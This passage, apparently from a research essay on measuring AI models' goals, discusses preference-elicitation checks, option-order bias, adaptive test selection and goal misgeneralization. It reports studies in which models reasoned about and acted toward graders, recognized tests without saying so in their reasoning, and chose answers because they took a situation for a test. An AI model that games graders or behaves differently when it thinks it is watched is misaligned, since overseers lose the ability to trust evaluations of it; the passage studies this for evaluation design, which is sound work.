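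*Utility Engineering* checked for this problem in GPT-4o and a smaller version of it by varying the language, punctuation, phrasing and labels of the options, and by placing the questions after long passages of software code. The estimated utilities remained strongly correlated. This is reassuring for that format, but the checks only compared different ways of asking for a preference and did not compare preferences with actions. The order of the options needs a separate check, because a model that always picks option A will choose each outcome half the time once the experimenter swaps the order. This looks like indifference if the two orders are pooled, but analysing them separately would reveal the habit.

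Human participants may also try to please an experimenter, but a language model may have had extensive training in situations that resemble tests. On evaluations designed to draw out such behavior, Højmark and colleagues found that the o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. They also cite a measurement of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes. In those episodes, neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

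These percentages show that a model's chance of recognizing a goal test can be well above zero, and that reading its reasoning will not always reveal that it has recognized one. They do not measure the chance for a particular test, which the coin example needs. Højmark and colleagues also give examples of models that noticed a conflict between a grader and a user, took it for a test and chose the user for that reason, which would make them look as if they followed their users.

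Adaptive selection could make recognition more likely, because the highest-scoring tests are those in which two goals conflict sharply, and such conflicts may be rare in ordinary use. These tests may also be unrepresentative. Anthropic similarly warns that the rates measured by its own automated search for harmful behavior are only a rough guide to how often the behavior arises, because the search is designed to find interesting failures and often adapts the scenarios to particular models. An experimenter who uses ADO to identify a goal would need a separate, representative set of tasks to estimate how often that goal affects behavior.

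The list of goals will probably be incomplete. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that something they did not test, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence behavior more than the grader does. A model may also pursue different goals in different settings, so they limit their conclusions to the kinds of tasks they tested.

Behavior that seems to show one simple goal can also fit several others. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the agent had learned to reach a yellow line. When the researchers offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89 percent of the time. An experimenter whose only hypotheses were "seeks the line" and "seeks a certain place" would not have thought to vary the color. Running some randomly varied tests and analyzing them separately may reveal such an omission through a wrong prediction.
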